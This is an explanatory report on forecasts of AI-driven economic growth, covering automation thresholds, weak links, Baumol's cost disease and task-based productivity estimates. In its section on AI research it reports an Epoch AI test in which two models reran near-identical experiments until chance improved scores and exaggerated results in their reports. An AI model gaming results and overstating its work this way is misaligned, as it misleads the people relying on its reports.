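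The next table shows how the threshold changes with different values of b.

| bS | bH | Automation needed in every sector | In hardware research alone | In software research alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 13% | 20% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 12% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 14% | 20% | impossible |
| 1 | 0.1 | 8% | 10% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 29% | 100% | 100% |

Changing bS makes little difference if automation spreads evenly across the economy, but it determines whether automating software alone can make growth explode. Since AI companies are starting with software, the estimate of bS, which is the less certain of the two, may matter more in practice.

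Forecasts from this model extrapolate mostly from the history of computing and depend little on long-run economic growth. Only the b for general research, 3.1, comes from economy-wide data. Even if general research never produced anything again, the threshold for automation in every sector would rise only from 13.4% to 14.3%.

### Does accelerating growth have to reach a singularity?

In models like this one, growth that keeps accelerating always reaches a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this result comes partly from the equations economists choose. Economists usually assume that a technology, A, improves at a rate proportional to some power of A, as in the hyperbolic growth equation.

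Ord's main counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A

Growth still accelerates without limit, but the second doubling takes about half as long as the first, the third about a third as long, and so on. If the first takes a year, ten doublings take 2.9 years, a hundred take 5.2 years and a thousand take 7.5 years. A becomes enormous but never infinite. Ord thinks this equation could apply if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew. But only a narrow range of equations behaves like this, and duplicated work or research getting harder could easily slow growth further.

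Ord's other argument is more important in practice. Both equations assume that every improvement immediately speeds up the next one, but developers have to design and train a new AI system, or manufacture a new chip, before it can contribute to research. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, and a singularity is impossible however large each improvement is.

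Ord describes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, the acceleration stops after 3.75 years, and computing speed then grows 16-fold a year, which is extremely fast but exponential.

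Growth would therefore stop accelerating some time before the singularity date in the six-year result. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to turn such a curve into an S-shape, but nobody knows how much growth would come before it levels off.

The threshold still matters if generation time has a limit, because AI progress could accelerate for several generations and the AI workforce could grow many thousandfold. The model may underestimate the effects, because it includes only the number of AI workers that the available computing can run. Ord points out that research would probably make them more intelligent too.

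### How much of AI research does AI do?

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its AI model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then examined how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to complete autonomy. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work. It led less than 1% in February, and in August it still did none of the work fully autonomously.

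The 26% figure exceeds the 13% and 17% thresholds, but it does not show that explosive growth has already begun, because it concerns one company's AI research and the model also requires automation in hardware. If fS were 0.26, the software term would contribute only 0.26 to the sum, and reaching 1 would still require automating about 15% of hardware research.

The 26% is not an estimate of fS. In the model, AI does its share of tasks without people, so doubling the AI workforce doubles the work done on those tasks. But a person still supervises the tasks Claude leads, and if supervisors are already busy, doubling the number of AI workers may add very little. On the other hand, AI can speed up tasks that people lead, which the 26% leaves out. The number of tasks also doesn't measure how much each one contributes to progress.

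Research includes choosing what to try, and AI does worse when it has to do this alone. Epoch AI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to find an idea, implement it, run experiments and improve on a strong existing method.

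GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for its slower training, and seems to have done so by copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and their reports exaggerated the results. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training did better but still didn't match the human method. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found something similar when it asked agents to train a small language model in fewer steps. The best models made much more progress than the others, but none invented a fundamentally new method.

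The 15% measures how much of one improvement a model achieved alone. It is not f either, because f is the share of tasks a model can take over within a larger project. An AI system that wrote all the code and ran every experiment but relied on people for good ideas would fail Epoch AI's test and still have a high f. The *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 describes a similar division of labour today, in which AI agents write code and carry out experiments while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

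### From faster progress to f

Another approach is to measure how much faster research has become. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, draws on non-public data from the company. Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, and found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

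Research speed can also double at very different values of f. Suppose the AI workforce is as productive as the human staff, and AI does half the tasks (f = 0.5). People can then concentrate on the other half, so every task gets twice as much work and research goes twice as fast. If the AI workforce is instead 100 times as productive, automating only about 9% of tasks (f = 0.09) gives the same doubling in this model.

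Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The explosion condition is meant to determine whether it compounds. A one-time doubling of research speed would bring future improvements forward, but diminishing returns could then slow progress again.

A lab could estimate f more directly by changing the size of its AI workforce while keeping its human staff and computing power for experiments the same. If doubling the AI workforce increased research effort by 10%, f would be about 0.14. A company could do this for software research today. But the model is more sensitive to hardware research, and neither Anthropic's estimate nor Epoch AI's test covers chip design or manufacturing.

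## Measuring how unautomated tasks hold growth back

Automated research can speed up technological progress without speeding up the whole economy as much, because most production still includes tasks that people have to do. How far those tasks hold output back depends partly on how well doing more of one task makes up for doing less of another. Economists make different assumptions about this and about the pace of automation, so their growth forecasts range from 2.5% in 2075 to more than 20% within a few years.

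### Software, haircuts and the elasticity of substitution

In the earlier software and haircut economy, software output per worker quadruples every decade and haircuts per worker stay constant, so after 40 years a unit of software costs 1/256 as much as a haircut. The elasticity of substitution, e, measures how buyers respond. If software gets 1% cheaper relative to haircuts, people buy about e% more software per haircut. The elasticity was 0.5 before, and the table shows how much depends on that choice. (It chains growth yearly instead of by decade, which gives slightly lower totals.)

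| Elasticity | Software's share of spending after 40 years | Size of the economy after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5% | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 20% | 3 times |
| 1.5 | 80% | 16 times |

When e is below 1, people need both goods, and extra software is a poor replacement for a haircut. Haircuts are a weak link, an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output. With an elasticity of 0.5, even free and unlimited software would make this economy only 1.6 times its original size, with every worker cutting hair. Conversable Economist quotes Charles Jones's example of a weak link, the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. Research has weak links too. Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

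Haircuts also get more expensive, even though hairdressers get no better at cutting hair. A hairdresser could write software instead, so pay in the two jobs has to rise together, and a haircut eventually costs 256 times as much software as it did at the start. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. When the elasticity is below 1, haircuts take up a growing share of spending, so the economy's growth rate falls towards that of its slowest sector.

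### Why cheap computing stayed a small part of GDP

*Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti, is the most detailed attempt to measure weak links from historical data. They circulated drafts in January and March and published the paper in November. The estimates below come from the March draft, in which they warn that "the numbers may change".

Jones and Tonetti point out that although computing power has grown enormously since the 1970s, the share of American business income that goes to computers is small and has been falling. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the boom of the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3.0%, because the price of computers fell faster than their use grew. Jones and Tonetti say that an elasticity below 1 predicts this falling share.

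The chart doesn't show how far below 1 the elasticity is. If computing per dollar grew 1.5-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the price of computing fell about 11,000-fold in the 23 years after 2000. If computers had kept doing the same tasks, an elasticity of 0.3 would have cut their share of income to less than 0.01%. The actual drop, from 4.3% to 3.0%, would imply an elasticity of 0.96 under the same assumption, or 0.92 if the price fell only 100-fold.

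But computers have taken over new tasks since 2000, which probably kept their share higher than it would otherwise have been. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the same is true of machines as a whole, where automation raises capital's share of income and better machines lower it. Computers' share therefore depends on both the spread of automation and the elasticity. Separating their effects requires a direct measure of how many tasks machines have taken over.

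### Dating seventy years of automation with ChatGPT

Jones and Tonetti treat production as a fixed set of tasks, each of which people or machines can do. This follows *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, in which Aghion, Jones and Jones modelled AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation. Official statistics give output, capital and labour for each industry, but nobody records which tasks machines do.

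Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each sector. Each had to be a task that people could do in principle and that firms needed in the past as well as today. The tool then estimated, at roughly ten-year intervals, how far machines had taken over each task. The average across tasks is the automated share, which for American private business was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

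The share of tasks left to people therefore fell from 67% to 19%, or by about 1.7% a year. Jones and Tonetti call this annual decline the automation rate. Between 1987 and 2017 it averaged 1.6% in retail, 3.2% in software and 4.2% in computer manufacturing.

In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called ChatGPT's automation dates the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. This would reveal random error but not a consistent bias, such as dating automation from a machine's invention instead of its widespread use.

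### What growth since 1950 owes to automation

With the automation rate in hand, Jones and Tonetti can split the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' advantage

The baseline includes people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity on all tasks. The machines' advantage is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

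Jones and Tonetti calculate the baseline from a measure of labour's productivity that grew by 2.3% a year between 1950 and 2023. Part of that growth would occur even if nobody improved, because when a machine takes over a task, workers can put more labour into each remaining task. With an elasticity of 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7% adds 1.7 / (1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points a year. Subtracting this from 2.3 leaves a baseline of −0.1. TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital received 35% of income on average, so machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

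The official data already exclude gains from education, which makes a baseline near zero less surprising after seventy years of progress. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today would probably be only slightly better than one in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

These figures are bounds that depend on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines do well at things people find hard, such as complex mathematics, but poorly at walking and seeing. If the assumption holds, the baseline is at most −0.1 and the machines' advantage is at least 3.6 points.

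Automating a task adds nothing to growth at first, because firms switch from people to machines when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as machines keep improving at a task where people would barely have improved. To measure that gain, Jones and Tonetti suppose that automation stopped in 1950. In this scenario, machines improve as fast as they really did, but only at the third of tasks they already performed. Those tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero by 2023, and further improvements in machines then hardly matter. In reality, capital's share rose to 42%.

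In this imagined history, the American private business sector loses at least 87% of its TFP growth. Its TFP in 2023 would have been only about 12% above its 1950 level, whereas it was actually 2.4 times the 1950 level. The next table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Machines' advantage, points a year | TFP growth lost without automation after 1950 |
|---|---|---|
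| Elasticity of 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| Elasticity of 0.3 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| Elasticity of 0.3, half the automation rate | 0.1 | not reported |

A loss of 134% means that TFP would have fallen. Automation accounts for most of the growth at each of these elasticities, but the result is much weaker if ChatGPT overstated the automation rate by a factor of two (last row). Machines would then have improved hardly any faster than people, and the same method would give a guaranteed loss of only a few percent. The 87% therefore depends far more on ChatGPT's dates than on the elasticity.

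Losses for single industries are lower, ranging from 20% in computer manufacturing to 57% in motor vehicles. This is partly because the imagined stop comes in 1987 for most of them, which leaves less time for losses to build up. The headline figure for private business has changed since the January draft, where the loss was "essentially all" of TFP growth.

If the finding is roughly right, steady growth has depended on machines continually taking over new tasks. This fits Charles Jones's view that a series of big ideas kept growth from slowing.

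### The gain from infinite productivity

Weak links put a ceiling on what AI can add by excelling at only some tasks. Jones and Tonetti derive that ceiling from the standard production function for tasks with a constant elasticity. For an elasticity of 0.5 and two groups of tasks, U and V, it is

1/Y = a/U + b/V

where a and b are constants. In a competitive market, each term's share of the right-hand side equals that group's share of total costs. Suppose U has a cost share of s and its output becomes infinite. The first term disappears, so 1/Y falls to (1 − s) times its old value and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s).

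For other elasticities below 1, 1/Y, U and V carry exponents, with Y^(−(1−e)/e) on the left. Removing the first term again leaves (1 − s) of the total, and solving for Y gives

output multiplies by (1 / (1 − s))^(e / (1 − e))

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is 1, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by 1/0.98, or 2%. With 0.3, the gain is 0.9%. Jones and Tonetti then consider AI that does half of all human work, roughly everything a remote worker could do. Labour receives about two-thirds of income, so s is a third. With an elasticity of 0.3 the exponent is 0.43, and they report a gain of 18%. (Using exactly one-third gives 19%.)

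The formula also clarifies a dispute between Benjamin Jones and Davidson over how much output would rise if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks. If those tasks make up half of costs, the formula gives Jones's 50% gain with an elasticity of 0.37 and Davidson's fourfold gain with 0.67. As the elasticity approaches 1, small differences in it change the result much more. With 0.96, the value that computers' share of income would imply if computers had always done the same tasks, automating a third of the economy would multiply output nearly 17,000-fold.

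The 18% leaves out two adjustments because the formula holds all other inputs fixed. If AI did half of human work, the people who used to do it could move to the other half. If they were as productive there as the people already in those jobs, the gain would rise from 19% to 48%. If firms also added capital in proportion to output, output would eventually rise 2.7-fold. Spread over 15 years, a 19% gain adds about 1.2 percentage points a year to growth, while a 2.7-fold rise adds nearly 7.

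The actual gain probably lies between these figures, because not every displaced programmer can become an electrician or a nurse. The 18% is a fair estimate of the immediate gain, before anyone changes jobs, but it is too low as a forecast for the following decades.

### Two simulations of the future

To study the transition, Jones and Tonetti use a model in which automation leads to further automation. Part of output pays for research, new ideas improve machines faster than they improve people, and better machines take over more tasks in production and research. They run the model with two sets of numbers.

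In the first scenario, AI continues the past pattern of American business, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 2% and reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth.

In the second case, machines throughout the economy improve as they did in computer manufacturing, where their advantage was 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If no essential task stays human, income becomes infinite around 2060. Charles Jones calls this case "Moore's Law everywhere". Jones's lecture slides from May give faster growth for it, reaching 13% by 2040.

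Other forecasts fall between these two or outside their range. Moll and Imas consider 4–5% growth over the next 10 to 15 years a reasonable baseline, close to where the second simulation starts. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, including Charles Jones, growth reaches 15% in 2030.

In both simulations, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, but if humans always do 3% of tasks, it eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their tasks. In the first simulation, however, the two paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so a forecaster could not use GDP figures from most of this century to tell which outcome to expect.

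The first simulation is also closer to an explosion than its modest growth suggests. Like the condition that Davidson and colleagues derived for automated research, Jones and Tonetti's model has a number that measures the strength of the feedback, and growth explodes if it exceeds 1. They consider a case in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. There the number is approximately

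(0.5 + automation rate / (1 − e)) / 3

with the automation rate in percent a year. The 0.5 is the yearly improvement in people, and the 3 is initial output growth. The past rate of 1.7% and an elasticity of 0.3 give a value just below 1, or 0.95 in the full model. Growth then climbs over a very long time to 19% a year. An automation rate of about 1.8% would be enough for an explosion, and so would an elasticity of 0.4 with the past rate. ChatGPT's dates are nowhere near precise enough to tell 1.7% from 1.8%. The slow acceleration is a firmer result than the long-run outcome, because growth takes decades to respond on either side of the line.

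### Epoch AI's opposing model

Epoch AI's simulation model, described in *GATE* (2025), starts from computing instead of past automation. It connects investment in computing, better algorithms and automation to the wider economy. In the model, more computing lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and pays for more computing.

In Epoch AI's model, growth on default settings can pass 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. Epoch AI therefore added three obstacles that might slow it: AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI will ever be able to do, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With these obstacles, growth was still 12% a year when 40% of tasks were automated, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies, and it became explosive at around full automation.

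GATE has weak links too. Its substitution parameter, ρ, is −0.65, which converts to an elasticity by

e = 1 / (1 − ρ) = 1 / 1.65 = 0.61

An elasticity of 0.61 between tasks is about twice Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. They cite an analysis of many earlier studies that found an average elasticity of 0.3 between capital and labour, and newer studies with values from 0.4 to 0.7. Since those figures include firms' ability to automate more tasks, Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks. By that reasoning 0.61 is high, though still within the range of the newer estimates.

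The next table compares the two values, assuming that AI becomes infinitely productive at part of the work people do and that labour receives two-thirds of income. In the last two columns, displaced workers can move and capital grows with output, which changes the exponent to 1/(1 − e) and replaces s with the share of human work.

| Human work that AI does | Other inputs fixed, e = 0.3 | Other inputs fixed, e = 0.61 | Workers move, e = 0.3 | Workers move, e = 0.61 |
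|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 1.2 times | 1.9 times | 2.7 times | 5.8 times |
| 95% | 1.5 times | 4.7 times | 72 times | 2,000 times |

Even with GATE's elasticity, automating 30% of the work people now do raises output at most 2.5-fold, which an economy growing at 20% a year would reach in five years. At an automation rate of 1.7% a year, machines would need 21 years to take over that 30%. GATE can produce 20% growth only because automation moves on quickly to further tasks, so its elasticity explains only part of the gap between the two forecasts.

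GATE's near-term results give good reason to doubt that speed. In the default simulation, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which GATE's developers, Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho, consider extremely unlikely. The simulation also puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about half of what all the world's workers earn. The largest commitment Potlogea and Ho mention is $500 billion. They suggest that investors may fear regulation or doubt that robots will become affordable, but say they cannot identify the main reason for the difference.

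The $25 trillion investment would pay off if GATE were right, so low actual investment could mean that investors are too cautious. It could equally mean that the model makes automation too easy. GATE leaves out the time firms take to adopt new technology and the need for robots in manual work, both of which would slow growth. It also leaves out general technological progress, which would raise growth. Potlogea and Ho offer GATE as a guide to what is possible and advise against confidence in either direction, which is reasonable given that almost nobody believes its forecast for next year.

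### Could AI automate faster than any past sector?

Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation still bases its speed on an industry that existed before modern AI. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, argues that this is too slow because earlier machines each did a narrow job, while general-purpose AI can apply what it learns from one task to another. The industry data end between 2017 and 2023, before such systems could have had much effect on them.

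The post predicts robots as capable as a typical person by around 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for several decades, such as caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects that AI will, by about 2030, be better than people at any of these tasks that growth requires. Later bottlenecks would come from things like energy supply instead of human labour.

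In Jones and Tonetti's method, if the capital share is stable, automation adds its annual rate divided by (1 − e) to growth, where e is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At an elasticity of 0.3, growth of 30% a year requires machines to take over about 18% of the remaining human tasks every year, more than four times the average rate in computer manufacturing. With GATE's elasticity of 0.61, the figure is about 10%. Bayesian Investor attributes Jones's slow-growth result almost entirely to a low elasticity, which a later draft reduced to 0.2. But doubling the elasticity from 0.3 cuts the required rate by less than half, and no sector in the data comes close even to that lower rate. The forecast for 2040 depends mainly on whether AI can automate tasks faster than any sector in the data has.

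The post's main evidence is METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long tasks. Those tasks are mostly computer work, so extending the trend to robots is a guess. Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning, since their development has taken more than 20 years from a well-known robot car race in 2005. However, general-purpose AI might not need the long, separate development that each earlier machine did.

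Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a different objection, that AI may change the numbers Jones and Tonetti take from the past. In their model, a new idea improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, but companies can aim research at the tasks that hold them back. Weak links make this more profitable over time, because the scarcest tasks earn a growing share of income. Companies have had the same incentive to automate haircuts and child care for a century, with little result, so it probably matters only if AI also makes those tasks easier to automate.

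Coey also suggests adding to the model digital workers whose number grows with investment. They would remove the main drag on growth, slow-growing human labour, but only in tasks they can do. AI might also help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would make research more productive than past data imply.

The elasticity could change as well. Jones and Tonetti assume that every task is done either by a person or by a machine, so a better machine never makes a person more productive at the same task. Coey notes that people often work with AI on a task. If a nurse with an AI assistant can look after twice as many patients, nursing becomes a less severe bottleneck even if no nurse is replaced. Firms can also redesign their work to avoid a scarce task, as shops did when they let customers serve themselves. Such changes take time, so estimates from a few years of data may understate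 how well an economy adapts over several decades.

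## Forecasting the next ten years from past technologies and task-level gains

Many forecasters look only about ten years ahead, which lets them avoid the question of how far automation will eventually go. Some assume that AI will repeat the productivity boom that followed electricity or computers. Others estimate how much of today's work AI will make cheaper, and by how much. Their forecasts still range from almost no extra growth to 15% a year.

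### Why electricity took so long

Thomas Edison built generating stations in New York and London in 1881. In 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Devine (1983) estimates that steam engines supplied about 80% of that power.

*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) explains the delay. A steam-powered factory drove its machines through long shafts and belts. At first, many owners used electric motors to turn the same shafts, because it rarely paid to replace a plant that still worked. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Firms could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey factories, and alter one department without shutting down the rest.

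Total factor productivity (TFP) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. But TFP across the whole private economy, which is the relevant figure for a GDP forecast, grew by only 2.0% a year in that decade, or 22% in total.

The boom also had causes other than electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and the real hourly wages of industrial workers were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade before. David and Wright think the boom came from the combination of new factories and more expensive, more stable labour. A forecaster who credits electricity with the whole boom may expect too much from the next technology.

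### Aghion and Bunel's forecast from past waves

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) calculates what would happen if AI raised productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe or computers did in the United States. The table shows labour productivity growth before, during and after each wave. The last row comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth* and covers private businesses outside farming.

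| Wave | Before | During | After | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–32) | 1.4% (1933–38) | 1.3 |
| Computers, United States | 1.4% (1984–95) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–17) | 0.8 |
| Computers, US businesses | 1.7% (1981–97) | 3.3% (1997–2005) | 1.4% (2005–18) | 1.6 |

Aghion and Bunel conclude that AI should add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker over the next decade, which would leave output per worker 8 to 14% higher than otherwise. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, the computer wave is twice as large as in the figures Aghion and Bunel use, because the two sets cover different parts of the economy and different years. The size of even a past wave is therefore uncertain by a factor of two.

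The economist Jonathan Haskel extrapolates from past investment in software and related assets. According to a talk announcement from MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, his central estimate is that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States but only about 0.3 points in Europe. In this approach, the productivity gain depends on how much firms invest as well as on the technology.

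The timing of the forecast is harder to defend than its size. Aghion and Bunel note that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. They count AI's thirty years from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, so they expect gains within a few years. Counting from 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer design behind today's language models, would move the gains to the late 2040s. A thirty-year lag may also be out of date. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds that steam and electricity had substantial lags, but doesn't say the same of computing.

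The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) also expects the full effects of AI to take time, because firms and whole economies have to reorganise. While they do, the productivity J-curve would make official figures understate progress.

How long a wave lasts depends on the kind of technology. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) points out that the light bulb raised productivity once, and the extra growth ended when every workplace had one. The electric dynamo raised growth for longer because it kept leading to new products and better factories. The microscope made research itself more productive, which can raise growth for longer still. Baily and colleagues find that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, but they do not estimate how much growth it will add. Aghion and Bunel's figure covers only the production of goods and services,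 so any gain from faster research would be in addition to it.

The forecast also depends on which past technologies are used as precedents. Baily and colleagues list 16 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to the internet, while Aghion and Bunel use two known for productivity booms. Choosing those two assumes that AI will bring a boom as well. Adding the resulting estimate to the steady 2% American growth trend could also count AI twice.

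### Acemoglu's calculation, line by line

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first circulated in 2024) estimates AI's effect on productivity from the tasks people do today, using a version of Hulten's theorem. When a task gets cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by the task's share of GDP multiplied by the percentage fall in its cost. If reviewing contracts accounts for 1% of GDP and AI cuts its cost by 30%, productivity rises by 0.3%. For small changes, this holds however easily one task can replace another, so the forecaster doesn't need to know the elasticity of substitution.

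For AI, the formula is

TFP gain = share of GDP that AI can affect × share worth automating × labour's share of costs × labour cost saved

The next table applies it to a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the US economy. Each line shows the amount left after multiplying by that input.

| Input | Acemoglu | Amount left | Aghion and Bunel | Amount left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP from tasks that AI can affect | 20% | $6.0 trillion | 60% | $18 trillion |
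| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | $1.4 trillion | 50% | $9.0 trillion |
| Labour's share of their cost | 53.5% | $740 billion | 57% | $5.1 trillion |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | $200 billion | 40% | $2.1 trillion |
| Gain as a share of GDP | | 0.66% | | 6.8% |

Acemoglu spreads the gain over ten years, so he estimates that AI adds only 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth. (In the 2024 draft, he used a labour share of 57%, which gives 0.71% over the decade.) Aghion and Bunel use the same formula and get 0.68 points a year, about ten times as much.

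MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, updated in November 2026, compares Aghion and Bunel's inputs with Acemoglu's. Their share of GDP that AI can affect is 3.0 times as large as Acemoglu's, and substituting it alone would raise Acemoglu's result from 0.66% to 2.0%. Their share worth automating is 2.2 times as large and would alone raise the result to 1.4%. Their saving is 1.5 times as large and would alone raise it to 1.0%. The remaining input in the table is 1.07 times as large. On a logarithmic scale, the share of GDP that AI can affect explains almost half of the gap between the two results, and the share worth automating explains another third.

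### Where the inputs come from

The largest difference arises partly because the two figures measure different things. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study of whether language models could significantly reduce the time a task takes. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. A job can depend heavily on abilities that AI has and still include many tasks that AI can't do. The second study also didn't measure shares of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel assume that these are similar to the shares it did measure.

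Acemoglu's 23% is the share of computer-vision tasks that American firms could have automated profitably at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel object that computing keeps getting cheaper. If costs fall by 22% a year, the share reaches about 50% in ten years, and if they halve every year, it reaches about 80%. This is a strong objection, because a ten-year forecast shouldn't hold the price of computing fixed.

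To estimate labour cost savings, Acemoglu averages a 14% productivity gain in customer service and a 40% gain in writing tasks to get 27%. Aghion and Bunel use 25% for customer service, because the gain grew after the first month, and add a 56% gain for programmers. Acemoglu thinks even 27% may be too high for much other work. According to Cunningham, Acemoglu lowers the ten-year gain to less than 0.53% because early trials studied tasks that are easy to learn, while many other tasks require judgement that depends on context.

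Several later forecasts reuse these inputs. Cunningham finds the same 23% in a 2025 forecast for Europe by Misch and colleagues, and in Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025). Penn Wharton estimates that AI could substantially affect 40% of GDP, and predicts that it will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. These forecasts all depend on one study of computer vision, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

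The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* adds links between industries, which the simple formula leaves out. For example, cheaper legal work lowers costs for the banks that buy it. The OECD model also accounts for Baumol's cost disease, which reduces the total gain.

Aghion and Bunel's two methods give closer results when both are expressed as labour productivity growth. Their task-based estimate is 0.68 points of extra TFP growth. Cunningham's long-run multiplier of about 1.5 converts this to 1.0 point of labour productivity growth, near the middle of the range they derive from past technology waves. This is limited reassurance, because the task-level inputs they consider plausible give anything from 0.07 to 1.24 points of extra TFP growth.

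### Inputs that later evidence has overtaken

Both calculations take their savings from trials of early language models, which mostly helped people with their work. AI now often does the whole task. According to usage data cited by Korinek and colleagues, people hand Anthropic's Claude models a task to carry out in about half of the conversations on the chat website and about three-quarters of the use through other companies' software.

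Acemoglu's 20% also looks too low as a ten-year limit on what AI can affect. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people already make significant use of Claude for tasks that account for 14% of work, even with assistance counted at half weight. The data are from late 2025 and cover only one of several AI assistants.

The evidence on savings is more mixed. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI cuts the cost of a task by 26 to 36% in mid-2026, based on field trials and leading firms, which is close to the older figures. An analysis of conversations with Claude implies a cut of about 80%, but people probably bring AI the tasks it does best, and the estimate can miss work done outside the conversation. The assumption that savings will stay at 27% for a decade now looks weak, but nobody has shown that the typical saving is close to 80%.

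Actual use remains low. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI does about 10% of the work within the tasks it affects, or 1.4% of all work. Acemoglu expected that share to reach 4.6% within ten years. Later evidence has made the estimates of what AI can do outdated, but his forecast of how much firms will use it could still be about right.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues published their three scenarios for the American economy through the Anthropic Institute. They divide each task into instances, such as one contract review, and assume AI does some and people do the rest. In the scenarios, AI affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of workers. The table shows their assumptions and results for the start of 2030.

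| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in cost when AI is used | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
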